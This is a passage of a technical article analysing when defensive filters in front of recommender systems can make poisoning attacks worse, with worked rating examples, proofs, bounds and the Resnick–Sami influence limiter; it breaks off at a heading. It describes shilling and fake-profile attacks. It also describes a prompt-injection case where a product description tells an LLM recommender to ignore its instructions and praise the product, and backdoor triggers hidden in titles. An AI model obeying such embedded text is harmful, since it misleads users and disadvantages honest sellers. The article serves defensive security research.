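# Worst-case guarantees for defensive filters placed in front of recommender systems

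## How a filter sits in front of a recommender and what it would mean to make things worse

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, streaming services and social networks all use them. The software learns from data the public supplies, including star ratings, clicks, purchases and sellers' product descriptions. Almost anyone can open an account or list a product, and some sellers supply false data. In an early study of the problem, *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) pointed to eBay members who bought good ratings from one another.

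Platforms commonly place a filter in front of the recommender to inspect incoming data or content and remove, rewrite or down-weight whatever it classifies as malicious or harmful. A filter that mistakenly removes genuine data leaves the recommender with less to offset the false data that gets through, so a platform might be easier to manipulate with the filter than without it. Determining whether this can happen requires a worked example and some definitions.

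### From ratings to a list

Suppose a shop sells five things to guitarists. Ana has rated three of them, and the shop wants to recommend one of the other two.

| | Guitar | Amp | Strap | Tuner | Capo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Leave the last row aside for a moment. One classic method, which Lam and Riedl tested, looks for users whose past ratings resemble Ana's and lets them vote. The predicted rating of user $u$ for item $i$ is

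$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the ratings of users $u$ and $v$. Everyone in the table averages 3 stars, and everyone's ratings of the first three products correlate perfectly with Ana's, so every weight is 1. Ben rates the tuner one star above his average and Cleo rates it two above hers, which gives Ana a prediction of 3 + 3/2 = 4.5. The capo gets 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. The shop sorts the products by prediction and shows the best $k$ of them, the top-k list. With $k = 1$, Ana sees the tuner.

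Now the capo's seller opens an account and enters the ratings in the last row. This is a fake profile, and the capo is its target item. The profile copies Ana's tastes so that it will count as similar to her, then gives the capo five stars and the tuner one. With one such profile, the tuner still leads, 3.33 to 2.67. With two, the capo leads, 3.25 to 2.75, and takes the tuner's place. A single profile could not have done this, whatever its ratings, because Ben's and Cleo's combined ratings put the tuner six points ahead and one profile can reduce that lead by at most four. Adding false data to what the recommender learns from is called a poisoning attack.

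Real attackers do not need to see Ana's ratings. Lam and Riedl's more effective fake profiles rated every film near its public average and gave the target films the top score. On data from 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens, 100 of these profiles increased the target films' appearances in users' top 40 nineteenfold.

Many later recommenders replace the explicit vote with learned numbers. Matrix factorisation, the standard example, fits a short vector to each user and each item so that the product of a user's vector and an item's vector reproduces the known rating or click. Fake profiles can distort these recommendations too, because the fitting treats their entries like those of real users.

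Recommenders built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can be attacked in another way. Their prompt contains the user's history and the candidate products' titles or descriptions, so a seller can attack by editing a listing, without fake accounts. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected edits that got products shown to more users. Some are crude, such as a command in the description for the model to ignore its instructions and praise the product. Others are hard to object to, such as one where the only change to the title of a beginner's guitar kit was an exclamation mark at the end.

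### Where a filter stands and what it does

A filter can stand in front of the training data, where it screens accounts or individual ratings before the recommender learns from them. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most widely used position for detecting fraudulent users. A filter can also stand between a seller's text and the language model that will read it, or just before ranking. Large platforms often gather a pool of candidate items with a method that needs little computation, then rank the pool with a model that needs much more, and a filter can drop candidates between the two steps. The social network X published the code of its feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and the feed discards duplicates, posts from muted accounts and some other posts before its main model scores the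 rest.

A filter's position matters because it can only act on the data that passes through it. The attack in *VENOMREC* (2026) rewrites item content. A filter that examined users' histories left the target's exposure rate almost unchanged, at 0.7174 compared with 0.7170 without the filter. In the same setting, two filters that worked on the text, which the attack alters, lowered the rate only slightly, to 0.7100 and 0.6820.

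Filters also differ in what they do with a suspicious entry. The simplest option is to delete it. If the entry is text, the filter can rewrite it instead, for example by correcting odd spellings or removing an embedded instruction. A filter can also keep the entry but reduce its influence. GraphRfi, a much-studied recommender with a built-in fraud detector, does this by estimating the probability that each user is genuine and multiplying that user's contribution to the training error by it. A user with a probability of 0.2 therefore counts a fifth as much as a user with a probability of 1.

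Whether a filter deletes an account or reduces its weight affects how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the capo's seller has entered one fake profile, which the undefended system (the same shop with no filter) withstands. A filter deletes Cleo's account in error and lets the fake profile through. Only Ben is left to vote against it, and the capo wins 3.5 to 2.5. If the filter had halved Cleo's weight instead, the two products would have tied at 3.

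### Counting a filter's mistakes

Cleo's deletion is a false positive, meaning that the filter treated genuine data or content as malicious. Researchers usually describe a detector by how often it makes this mistake and how often it misses malicious data or content. Yang and colleagues' detector caught 88% of the manipulated Amazon titles in their test and flagged 3% of the genuine ones. A hypothetical shop has 10,000 listings, 100 of them manipulated, and a filter with the same rates.

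| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Genuine | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of manipulated listings that the filter flags, here 88 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of genuine listings that it flags, here 297 out of 9,900, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged listings that are manipulated, here 88 out of 385, or 23%. When manipulation is rare, even a good detector flags mostly genuine listings. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 97% with the same two rates because half of the titles in their test were manipulated.

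A stricter setting does not remove the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more fraudsters but also wrongly flags more genuine users.

None of these rates measures what happens to the recommendations. Deleting Cleo hands Ana's list to the attacker, while deleting a customer whose tastes have nothing in common with Ana's would not move her list at all, and both count as one false positive. So researchers also measure the lists themselves. The target hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose top-k list contains the target item. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, define it for a set of target items $T$ as

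$$\text{T-HR@}k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{\left|\{u \in U \setminus U_t : t \in L_{u,1:k}\}\right|}{|U \setminus U_t|}$$

where $U$ is the set of genuine users, $U_t$ is the set of those who have already interacted with item $t$, and $L_{u,1:k}$ is user $u$'s top-k list. In the guitar shop only Ana has yet to rate the capo, so the ratio is 0 while she sees the tuner and 1 once she sees the capo.

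The hit ratio ignores an item's position in the list, but nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes it into account. Each relevant item at position $m$ adds $1/\log_2(m+1)$ to a total, and nDCG divides that total by the highest one any ordering could reach. If a user wants exactly one item, the list scores 1 with that item first, 0.63 with it second and 0.5 with it third. When "relevant" means what users themselves went on to choose, a high nDCG means good recommendations. Some papers instead compute nDCG for the attacker's target items, in which case a high score is bad because it means those items rank near the top.

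### Vulnerability is a maximum

An attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may do. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, state theirs exactly: at most $H$ fake users, each with at most $B$ ratings, run by an attacker who knows the data and the recommendation algorithm. Write $\mathcal{A}(b)$ for all the attacks that a budget $b$ allows, and $\text{harm}(a, F)$ for the damage that attack $a$ does to a system with filter $F$, on some fixed measure such as the target hit ratio. The vulnerability of the filtered system is then

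$$V_F(b) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(b)} \text{harm}(a, F)$$

and $V_0(b)$ is the same maximum for the undefended system. The filter makes things worse if $V_F(b) > V_0(b)$ for some budget $b$. In the guitar shop, with a budget of one fake profile, $V_0$ is 0 and the filter that deletes Cleo raises it to 1.

The most damaging attack with the filter may differ from the most damaging attack without it. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the filter, will choose whatever works best against it. Running one fixed attack with and without the filter therefore does not show whether the filter makes the worst case worse.

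Averaging over several attacks doesn't either, as Lai and colleagues' results on Amazon film ratings show. They tested a matrix-factorisation recommender against an older attack, PoisonT, and their own, MetaC. The filter in the table below is a down-weighting detector they used as a baseline. The figures are target hit ratios for top-10 lists, and the averages and maxima are calculated from them.

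| Fake users, as a share of all users | Measure | Undefended | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | PoisonT | 0.201 | 0.274 |
| | MetaC | 0.350 | 0.264 |
| | Average of the two | 0.276 | 0.269 |
| | Larger of the two | 0.350 | 0.274 |
| 0.7% | PoisonT | 0.359 | 0.272 |
| | MetaC | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| | Average of the two | 0.392 | 0.364 |
| | Larger of the two | 0.424 | 0.456 |

At the smaller budget, the filter made PoisonT more effective, but an attacker who could choose between the two attacks still did worse than without the filter. At the larger budget, the filter lowered the average effect of the two attacks but raised the maximum. Someone reading only the averages would call the filter a success, but an attacker would switch to MetaC and do better than without the filter. The maximum rose by only 0.032, and some of that may be noise between training runs.

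The damage done by the stronger of two tested attacks is only a lower bound on the true maximum. An untested attack might do more damage to the filtered system or to the undefended one, so comparing tested attacks can suggest whether the filter makes things worse but can't settle it. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), every defence, including one that detects and removes fake users, weakened every attack tested, which is encouraging but doesn't cover untested attacks. Zhang and colleagues' survey defines a robust recommender as one whose performance stays nearly constant under every change to the training data up to a given size, but it uses a single attack to compare defences against malicious users. This is a normal compromise, since nobody can run every attack. Covering them all requires either a proof about the filter or a certificate, which is a computed bound that holds for every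 attack within the budget. For some filters, a short proof shows that $V_F$ never exceeds $V_0$.

### Three kinds of loss

So far we have measured harm by the attacker's success. A platform can also lose by giving everyone worse recommendations, and by being unfair to users or sellers whose data it filters out by mistake. Each of these losses can rise or fall without the others.

Lam and Riedl's attack with 100 fake profiles succeeded while barely changing general quality. The target films spread through the top-40 lists, but the average error of predicted ratings grew by 0.019 on a five-star scale. An operator who watched only that error could easily have missed the attack.

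A filter can also lower recommendation quality when nobody is attacking. On Yelp data with no fake users, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove noisy interactions reduced the share of users' held-out choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations from 3.762% to 3.410%, a drop of roughly a tenth. With GraphRfi, the share fell only to 3.726% in the same test, so the loss depends heavily on the filter.

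The harm to people whose items are wrongly filtered out is the easiest to overlook. *C3H* (2026) tested three content filters in front of a recommender, each tuned to reject between 5% and 10% of clean items. The attack's exposure rate changed by less than 0.004, and recommendation quality for genuine users held up. Neither measure captures the harm to honest sellers. In a shop with 10,000 honest listings, rejection at that rate would remove 500 to 1,000 of them while providing almost no protection. An attacker can also do this harm deliberately by getting the filter to remove a competitor's product. This is an induced false positive, one that occurs only because of something the attacker did.

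An undefended system wrongly filters nobody, so any filter that ever errs does worse on this last measure. The open questions are how large the harm can get and who can cause it. For the attacker's success and for general quality, the worst case may be better or worse with a filter than without one.

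## When a filter provably cannot make things worse, shown on a small rating system

A filter that deletes only fake profiles cannot make the recommender behind it more vulnerable. The recommender receives all the genuine data and any fake profiles the filter missed, and the attacker could have produced the same dataset without the filter by submitting only those fake profiles. No published work on recommenders appears to state this result, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

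### The argument

Let $D$ be the genuine data and $P$ a set of at most $k$ fake profiles. Write $h(S)$ for the harm that results when the recommender learns from a dataset $S$. Without a filter, the recommender learns from $D \cup P$, the genuine and fake data together, so

$$V_0(k) = \max_{|P| \le k} h(D \cup P).$$

Now suppose that, for every $P$, the filter returns $D \cup P'$ for some subset $P'$ of $P$. Since $P'$ contains at most $k$ profiles, it is itself an attack within the budget, so $h(D \cup P')$ can't exceed the maximum above, $V_0(k)$. This holds for every $P$, including one that an adaptive attacker designs after reading the filter's source code, so $V_F(k) \le V_0(k)$.

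Nothing here depends on how good the filter is. It could delete fake profiles by the toss of a coin, or the attacker could pick which ones it deletes, and the inequality would still hold. The harm $h$ can be the target hit ratio or a loss of general quality, as long as it depends only on the data that reach the recommender. (If training has a random element, take $h$ to be the average over training runs.)

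A filter can satisfy the inequality and still be useless. Suppose every genuine account in a shop is at least a week old, and a filter deletes all younger accounts. It never deletes a genuine account, so it can't make things worse. But a seller who opens his fake accounts eight days before using them does as much damage as he would without the filter.

The closest published work is on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as spam and not spam. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), describe a filter by the set of data points it accepts. An attacker of the filtered system can use only points from that set, so the filter's value depends on how much damage those points can do. They also assume that the filter keeps the clean points that matter to the classifier, which serves the same purpose as leaving $D$ intact. The usual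 notation for recommenders includes no such condition. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the filtered data as $\mathcal{D}' = f_{filter}(\mathcal{D})$, where the filter may remove anything.

### A filter can improve a clumsy attack

The inequality compares the worst attack on the system with the filter to the worst attack on the system without it. A particular attack can still do more damage with the filter than without it, even if the filter never changes genuine data.

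Suppose a shop ranks items by average rating. Item X has ten 5-star and ten 1-star ratings, all genuine, for an average of 3.0. Item Y has twenty genuine 4-star ratings. People can rate only what they have bought, and the seller of X has his fake accounts buy only X because he gets that money back. Each fake profile therefore consists of one rating of X.

The seller buys ten accounts from a vendor. Seven give X five stars, but the vendor set up the other three carelessly, and they give it one star. The average rating of X becomes 98/30, or 3.27. A filter then deletes the three careless accounts and misses the other seven, which makes the attack more effective by raising the average to 95/27, or 3.52. But ten accounts that all gave five stars would have raised it to 3.67 without the filter, so the worst that ten accounts can do is no worse with the filter than without it.

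When a fixed attack does better against a filtered recommender in an experiment, the attack may have been a poor one that the filter happened to improve.

### What else has to stay the same

The argument needs six conditions:

- The filter never removes genuine data.
- The filter only deletes and does not rewrite.
- A budget that allows an attack also allows any part of that attack.
- The recommender and its settings are the same with and without the filter.
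- The measure of harm is the same too.
- The platform keeps its other safeguards when it installs the filter.

The budget condition, that the attacker can also make smaller attacks, fails if the vendor sells only complete packages and the seller can't get accounts elsewhere. The highest average he can reach is then 3.27 without the filter and 3.52 with it, so the filter makes the worst case worse. Some formal models also fix the size of the attack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) has the attacker add exactly a set number of poisoned points, whereas allowing at most that number would have satisfied the condition. In practice the difference is probably small, since an attacker who wants a smaller attack can usually pad it with points that have little effect.

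The proof may not hold for a filter that rewrites entries, because it relies on the attacker being able to produce the filter's output himself. Suppose the attacker is a seller whose budget lets him alter at most three characters of a product title. He can't turn "Beginner guitar kit" into "Top-rated guitar kit for new players", but a filter that paraphrases titles with a language model might, and the result could rank above anything he was able to write.

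A paraphrasing filter changes honest listings as well as poisoned ones. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) tested a filter that rewrote the text of every item against an attack that hides trigger patterns in titles. The rewriting cut the attack's success considerably, but it also lowered recommendation quality substantially when there were no poisoned items. If harm means lost quality, this filter makes the system worse even when the attacker's budget is zero.

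Down-weighting raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can submit a fraction of an account. This doesn't matter for an average rating, because the average moves in only one direction as the weight of one fake rating goes from 0 to 1. Its highest value is therefore at one of the two ends, where the filter either deletes the rating or accepts it in full. This isn't guaranteed for a recommender that fits vectors to users and items.

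**Settings.** Suppose the shop lists only items with at least 20 ratings. A new item with ten fake 5s and no genuine ratings stays off the list. The operator installs a filter, trusts it, and lowers the minimum to five. If the filter misses the ten fake ratings, the new item goes to the top of the list. Other settings can do less visible damage. Koh and colleagues point out that increasing regularisation can make a classifier easier to attack, even though regularisation limits how far any single data point can pull a model.

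In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang and colleagues placed a detector in front of a recommender and excluded the users it classified as fake. It wrongly excluded 4% to 5% of normal users in a film dataset and about 7% in a video dataset. They then measured harm by the hit ratio, the share of users who see the target item, among the normal users who remained. Excluding users can change this ratio even if nobody's list changes. If 10 of 100 users see the target item and the filter excludes seven of the other 90, the ratio rises from 10% to 10.8%. If it excludes seven of the 10 instead, the ratio falls to 3.2%. The excluded people may still be using the site and seeing a generic list of popular items, as Fang and colleagues suggest.

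With fake users at 3% of normal users, the hit ratio of the strongest attack on the video data fell from 18.3% to 10.3% once the detector was in place. Even if every excluded user had seen the target, leaving them out of the count would only have lowered the ratio to 11.9%, so at least part of the improvement is real. On the film data, the ratio fell from 1.34% to 0.66%, but the detector excluded 4.8% of normal users, and leaving out that many could more than account for the whole drop.

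**Other safeguards.** The rule that only buyers may rate also protects the system, because it makes fake ratings expensive. *Security of Online Reputation Systems* (Sun and Liu, 2012) lists it among the standard defences and mentions eBay and Amazon as users of it. Suppose the rule limits the seller of X to ten fake ratings, which leaves X at 3.67, below Y. The shop then installs a filter that deletes half of all fake ratings and never a genuine one, and it drops the purchase rule as unnecessary. The seller now submits 50 fake ratings of X. Twenty-five survive, and X rises to 185/45, or 4.11, ahead of Y. The filter worked as promised, but the inequality compares the two systems at the same $k$, and dropping the purchase rule let $k$ rise from 10 to 50.

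### No false positives until the attack starts

The hardest condition to check is that the filter never removes genuine data, because a filter can meet this condition on all the data the operator has seen and still violate it as soon as somebody attacks.

The shop again has its purchase rule in place and faces at most ten fake ratings of X. It now adds a filter that deletes any rating more than 2.5 stars from the item's average. On clean data, every rating of X is 2 stars from its average of 3.0, and every rating of Y equals its average of 4.0, so the filter deletes nothing and its false positive rate is zero.

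Now the seller adds ten fake 5s, which raises the average of X to 110/30, or 3.67. The genuine 1-star ratings are 2.67 stars from this average, so the filter deletes all ten of them. It keeps the fake 5s, which are only 1.33 stars away. Only 5-star ratings are left, so X's average becomes 5.0 and X takes first place from Y. Without the filter, X's average would have been 3.67, the highest that ten added ratings for X could make it. If harm is 1 when X outranks Y and 0 otherwise, then $V_0(10) = 0$ and $V_F(10) = 1$.

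Ten accounts are more than the seller needs:

| Fake 5s | Average of X, undefended | Genuine 1s deleted | Average of X, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3.46 | 0 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3.52 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 21 | 4.02 | 10 | 5.00 |

Putting X ahead of Y takes 21 fake ratings without the filter but only seven with it. The seventh pushes the average past 3.5, which makes the filter remove half of the genuine ratings at once.

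The deleted 1s are induced false positives. They do not occur in clean data, so a false positive rate of zero there does not rule them out. The example is artificial, and few real products have ratings split so evenly between the extremes. But experiments on larger systems have also found defences that do worse than no defence, including some tested in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) on recommenders trained across users' devices.

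What goes wrong is that the filter works out what a normal rating looks like from data that the attacker has already altered. Suppose the operator had instead fixed the reference point for X at 3.0 before the attack. The 1s and the 5s would all lie 2 stars from it, and the filter would never delete any of them. More generally, if a filter judges each entry by a fixed rule, without looking at the other entries, then a genuine entry that passes on clean data also passes under every attack. For such a filter, zero false positives on the whole of $D$ does establish the condition. (New genuine ratings would need a fresh check.)

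Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish fixed filters from those that compute their rule from the attacked data. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 30% poisoned data, they calculated that a fixed filter would hold the classifier's error to about 7%. Against a filter that used the attacked data, their attack drove the error to 40%. This compares one filter with another, so it doesn't show that the weaker one was worse than having none. An attacker who shifts the rule can let harmful points in as well as push genuine ones out.

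A fixed rule requires knowing what clean data look like before the attacks begin, which is not always possible. All five detectors that Koh and colleagues study compute their rules from genuine and poisoned data combined. One removes points far from the average of their category, which is the filter on X with more dimensions. The detector of Fang and colleagues relies partly on features of this type, such as the average squared gap between a user's ratings and the average ratings of the same items. For a user who has rated only X and gave it one star, this feature rises from 4.0 on clean data to 7.1 after ten fake 5s, while for the fake accounts it is 1.8. It therefore makes the genuine user look more suspicious than the fake accounts, although the detector combines five features and would not necessarily delete that user.

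### Making honest raters look dishonest

In the shop the false positives are almost a side effect, since the seller wanted to add 5s anyway. Attackers can also cause them deliberately. Many rating systems raise a rater's score when the rater agrees with the consensus, and give less weight to raters with low scores. Sun and Liu describe an attack on these systems called RepTrap. The attacker finds good items with few ratings and has his accounts rate them badly until the bad ratings are in the majority. The system then marks the items as poor, lowers the scores of the honest people who praised them, and raises the scores of the fake accounts. After doing this to several items, the attacker moves on to his real target, where his accounts now have more weight and honest raters have less.

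Sun and Liu simulated a file-sharing network with 1,000 honest users and 50 fake accounts that try to get the most popular file marked as low quality. They compared the RepTrap attack with one in which the fake accounts only build up their own scores, by rating other files honestly. In conditions where the second attack succeeded 10% of the time, RepTrap succeeded 60% of the time. Much of RepTrap's strength comes from lowering honest users' scores. In their overview of defences, Sun and Liu identify two kinds that help RepTrap: those that use rater scores, and those that treat ratings far from the majority opinion as dishonest.

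The simulation ran both attacks on the same system, so it does not compare that system with plain averaging. Sun and Liu also report a contest that does provide this comparison. Contestants, each with up to 50 fake accounts, tried to distort the ratings of televisions against a background of genuine ratings from BestBuy. The organisers collected 252 valid attacks, and Sun and Liu measured how far each one moved the targets' scores.

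| Method | Average shift, all attacks | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.600 | 1.22 |
| Filter based on majority opinion | 0.538 | 1.27 |
| Detectors of sudden changes, plus rater scores | 0.113 | 0.341 |

The filter based on majority opinion lowered the average shift but slightly raised the largest one, by 0.05 stars. We can't tell from the figures whether deleted honest ratings caused the increase. The method in the last row looks for periods in which ratings change suspiciously. Honest people also rate during those periods, so it presumably deletes some genuine ratings too, yet it reduced the largest shift by more than 70%. A filter that removes genuine data may therefore be far better than no filter, even though the proof no longer applies to it.

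Platforms sometimes knowingly accept such false positives. Steam, Valve's PC games store, has a procedure for "review bombs", in which large numbers of people post negative reviews over something other than the game itself. According to Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, Valve's staff mark the period of the flood, and the game's score then excludes reviews from that period. Ordinary buyers who reviewed the game during that time also lose their influence on the score, although their reviews stay readable and users can choose to see scores that count every review. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* reports Valve's reasoning that the score is more accurate for most users without these complaints. In principle, a developer with a bad release could stage an off-topic flood against their own game to keep honest criticism posted at the same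 time out of the score. Valve's staff check each case before excluding any reviews, which should make this harder.

### A few deletions in one place

A filter with a low overall false positive rate can still do a great deal of damage to one item. Suppose a shop has 10,000 genuine ratings and its filter wrongly deletes six of them, a rate of 0.06%. If those six were spread over the catalogue, deleting them would hardly change anything. But if they all belong to one item with 12 genuine ratings and ten fakes, the deletions raise the fakes' share of its ratings from 45% (10 of 22) to 62.5% (10 of 16).

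It matters especially that the fakes' share crosses one half if the shop has chosen a score that resists manipulation. The standard example is the median, the middle value once the ratings are in order. If the 12 genuine ratings are all 2s and the fakes are all 5s, the median is 2 before the deletions and 5 after them. The average, which has no such protection, rises from 3.36 to 3.88. An item's $k$ fakes outnumber its remaining genuine ratings once $k > n - d$, where $n$ is the original number of genuine ratings and $d$ is how many of them the filter deletes. Each wrong deletion therefore reduces the number of fake accounts the attacker needs by one. Items with few ratings, such as new products, are the most exposed.

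Wrong deletions are likely to cluster because a filter applies the same rule to similar entries. If it wrongly deletes one dissatisfied customer's rating, it tends to delete the others' too, as it did when it deleted all ten 1-star ratings of X.

### The bound that survives mistakes

Most filters delete some genuine data, so a guarantee that allows for it would be more useful. Suppose the filter still only deletes, and that it never removes more than $d$ genuine profiles, whatever the attacker does within his budget. Its output is then $(D \setminus R) \cup P'$, where $R$ is the set of genuine profiles it removed, at most $d$ of them, and $P'$ is the set of fakes it missed, at most $k$. An attacker on the undefended system could produce this dataset if he were able to add $k$ profiles and also delete $d$ genuine ones. Hence

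$$V_F(k) \;\le\; V_0(k, d) = \max_{|R| \le d,\; |P| \le k} h\big((D \setminus R) \cup P\big).$$

This is the earlier result when $d = 0$. For larger $d$, the filter may make things worse, but no more than the power to delete $d$ profiles would.

For X and Y the bound is easy to work out. Compare every rating of X with the 4 stars it has to beat. A 5 is worth +1 and a 1 is worth −3, so the genuine ratings add up to −20. Each fake 5 adds 1 to this total, and each deleted 1 adds 3. X therefore overtakes Y exactly when

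$$k + 3d > 20,$$

where $d$ counts deleted 1s. Deleting ratings of Y does nothing, since they are all the same. With ten fakes, three deletions leave X at 3.96 and four bring it to 4.08. Any filter that can never delete more than three genuine ratings is thus safe against ten fakes. Against 20 fakes, a single wrong deletion is enough to put X ahead.

This can reverse an operator's ranking of two filters. Koh and colleagues consider filters that discard a fixed share of the data, such as the most unusual 5%. If the shop applies such a filter to each item's ratings, rounding down, it deletes one rating of X and one of Y on clean data, a false positive rate of 5%. With ten fakes, X has 30 ratings, so the filter deletes one of them, and X can't rise above 3.76. This filter is provably safe here despite its false positives, while the filter with a false positive rate of zero lets the attacker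 take first place. However, a cap on deletions also limits how many fakes a filter can catch.

Limiting $d$ without a fixed cap is harder. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) analyses a filter from robust statistics that finds the direction in which the data are most spread out and trims the extremes along it, using a random cutoff. Under certain conditions, each round of trimming removes on average at least as many corrupted points as clean ones. There are only $k$ corrupted points, so the filter removes at most $k$ clean points in expectation. An unlucky run can remove more, and even $d = k$ is too much for X, because ten fakes and ten deletions take it to 5.0.

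That filter would have left X at 3.67. It trims only when the ratings are more spread out than genuine data could explain. The genuine ratings of X have a variance of 4.0, and ten fake 5s lower it to 3.56 because they add to the genuine 5s. With its limit set from the genuine variance, the filter would find nothing to trim. The bound describes the worst that a filter with a given $d$ could do, and a particular filter may do much better.

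Robust statistics has long separated attackers who can only add data from those who can also remove it. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) traces the weaker attacker to a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The gap between the two can be modest. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) estimates a bell-shaped distribution from data in which a share $\varepsilon$ comes from an attacker. If the attacker can only add points, the paper's algorithm keeps the error proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the attacker can also remove points, there is evidence that no efficient method does better than about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ is roughly twice as much, ignoring constants. The paper also warns that an algorithm that throws out good points creates the setting with removals, where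 the paper's guarantee no longer holds. This is the same observation as the bound above, applied to statistical estimation.

Deletions do less damage to bell-shaped data, because few points lie far from the middle. For X, one deletion has the same effect as three additions, and an attacker can succeed with deletions alone. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies attackers who only remove data, which it calls selective censoring. It measures an attacker's strength by a number $\varepsilon$, and at least a share $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the data must survive. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker may hide half of the data, which for X is enough to hide the ten 1s and raise the average to 5.0 without adding fake ratings.

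For a real recommender, nobody can find $V_0(k, d)$ by hand, so a certificate has to take its place. Some classifiers already have certificates that cover deletions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. Adding or deleting one training example affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. If the winning category leads by enough votes, no attack of a given size can overturn it. A certificate that tolerates 500 insertions or deletions would therefore cover 400 fakes together with a filter that wrongly deletes up to 100 genuine examples. For recommenders, *PORE* (2023) computes certificates against fake users. A certificate that covers only additions extends to a recommender with a filter in front only if the filter leaves all the genuine data in place.

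## The influence limiter: a proven cap on damage and its cost to genuine raters

The influence limiter, a 2007 design by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan, accepts every rating but restricts how much damage the person behind it could do, so it doesn't have to decide which ratings are fake. It limits the influence of every newcomer, genuine or fake, so the proof that a filter can't make things worse doesn't cover it. Its own guarantee caps the total damage that a given number of fake profiles can do. Resnick and Sami also worked out what genuine raters lose in exchange.

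### Earning influence

The idea for the influence limiter comes from prediction markets, where people bet on a future event and each bet shifts the current estimate. A trader profits if her trade moved the estimate toward the truth. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami apply the same accounting to a recommender's predictions for one user, the target.

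Suppose the target is Ana, and the guitar shop predicts the probability that she will like each product. The outcome is 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and the error is the squared gap between prediction and outcome. When Ben rates a product, the limiter does the following:

1. It records the prediction for Ana just before and just after Ben's rating.
2. Once Ana has rated the product herself, it compares the two errors. If Ben's rating reduced the error, he gains the difference as credit, and if it increased the error, he loses the difference.
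3. Before his next rating takes effect, it works out how much that rating could increase the error if it proved wrong. If the answer exceeds his credit plus a small starting allowance, the limiter shrinks the change in the prediction until it no longer does.

The starting allowance is $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake profiles the operator wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage the operator will tolerate.

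With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, Ben's starting allowance is 0.01. His first rating would normally raise the prediction for the tuner from 0.5 to 0.8. If Ana then disliked the tuner, the error would be 0.64 instead of 0.25. This increase of 0.39 is far above Ben's allowance, so the limiter caps the prediction at 0.5099. Ana likes the tuner, so the error falls from 0.25 to 0.2402 and Ben earns the difference of 0.0098, which raises his allowance to 0.0198.

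If Ben keeps being right about products that start at 0.5, his limit rises to 0.039, 0.075, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.41. After six correct ratings it has passed 0.39, so his seventh rating takes full effect. With $n = 10{,}000$ the allowance is 0.0001, and he needs 13 correct ratings to pass 0.39.

### Why the total stays below c

Let $\Delta_{j,i}$ be the amount by which rater $j$'s rating of item $i$ reduced the error, which is negative if the error went up. The limiter guarantees for every new item $m$ that

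$$-\Delta_{j,m} \;\le\; \frac{c}{n} + \sum_{i<m} \Delta_{j,i}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{i \le m} \Delta_{j,i} \;\ge\; -\frac{c}{n}.$$

A rater's running total can never fall below $-c/n$, whatever ratings he gives and whenever he gives them. To do more damage than this allowance, a profile must first have reduced the error by at least the excess. The net damage from $n$ fake profiles is therefore at most $c$.

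Resnick and Sami call a recommender $(n, c)$-robust if no attacker with at most $n$ fake identities can cause more than $c$ of total immediate damage across all items. They show that the limiter has this property under mild technical assumptions about the attack. Unusually, they need no assumption about how many raters are honest, whereas most defences fail once fake profiles are in the majority. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

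In squared error, damage of $c = 1$ is enough to turn one prediction from exactly right to exactly wrong, which may be all that a seller with a single target item wants. Suppose Ana would dislike the capo and the prediction for it stands at 0.5. Seventy-five new fake profiles, each using its allowance of 0.01, can push the prediction to 1.0. This uses up their allowances for Ana, but it puts the capo at the top of her list. Because the limiter keeps a separate allowance for each target user, the same profiles can do this to every other user.

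Lowering $c$ to 0.1 would stop the 100 profiles from raising the prediction above 0.59. It would also make genuine raters wait longer.

### What genuine raters pay

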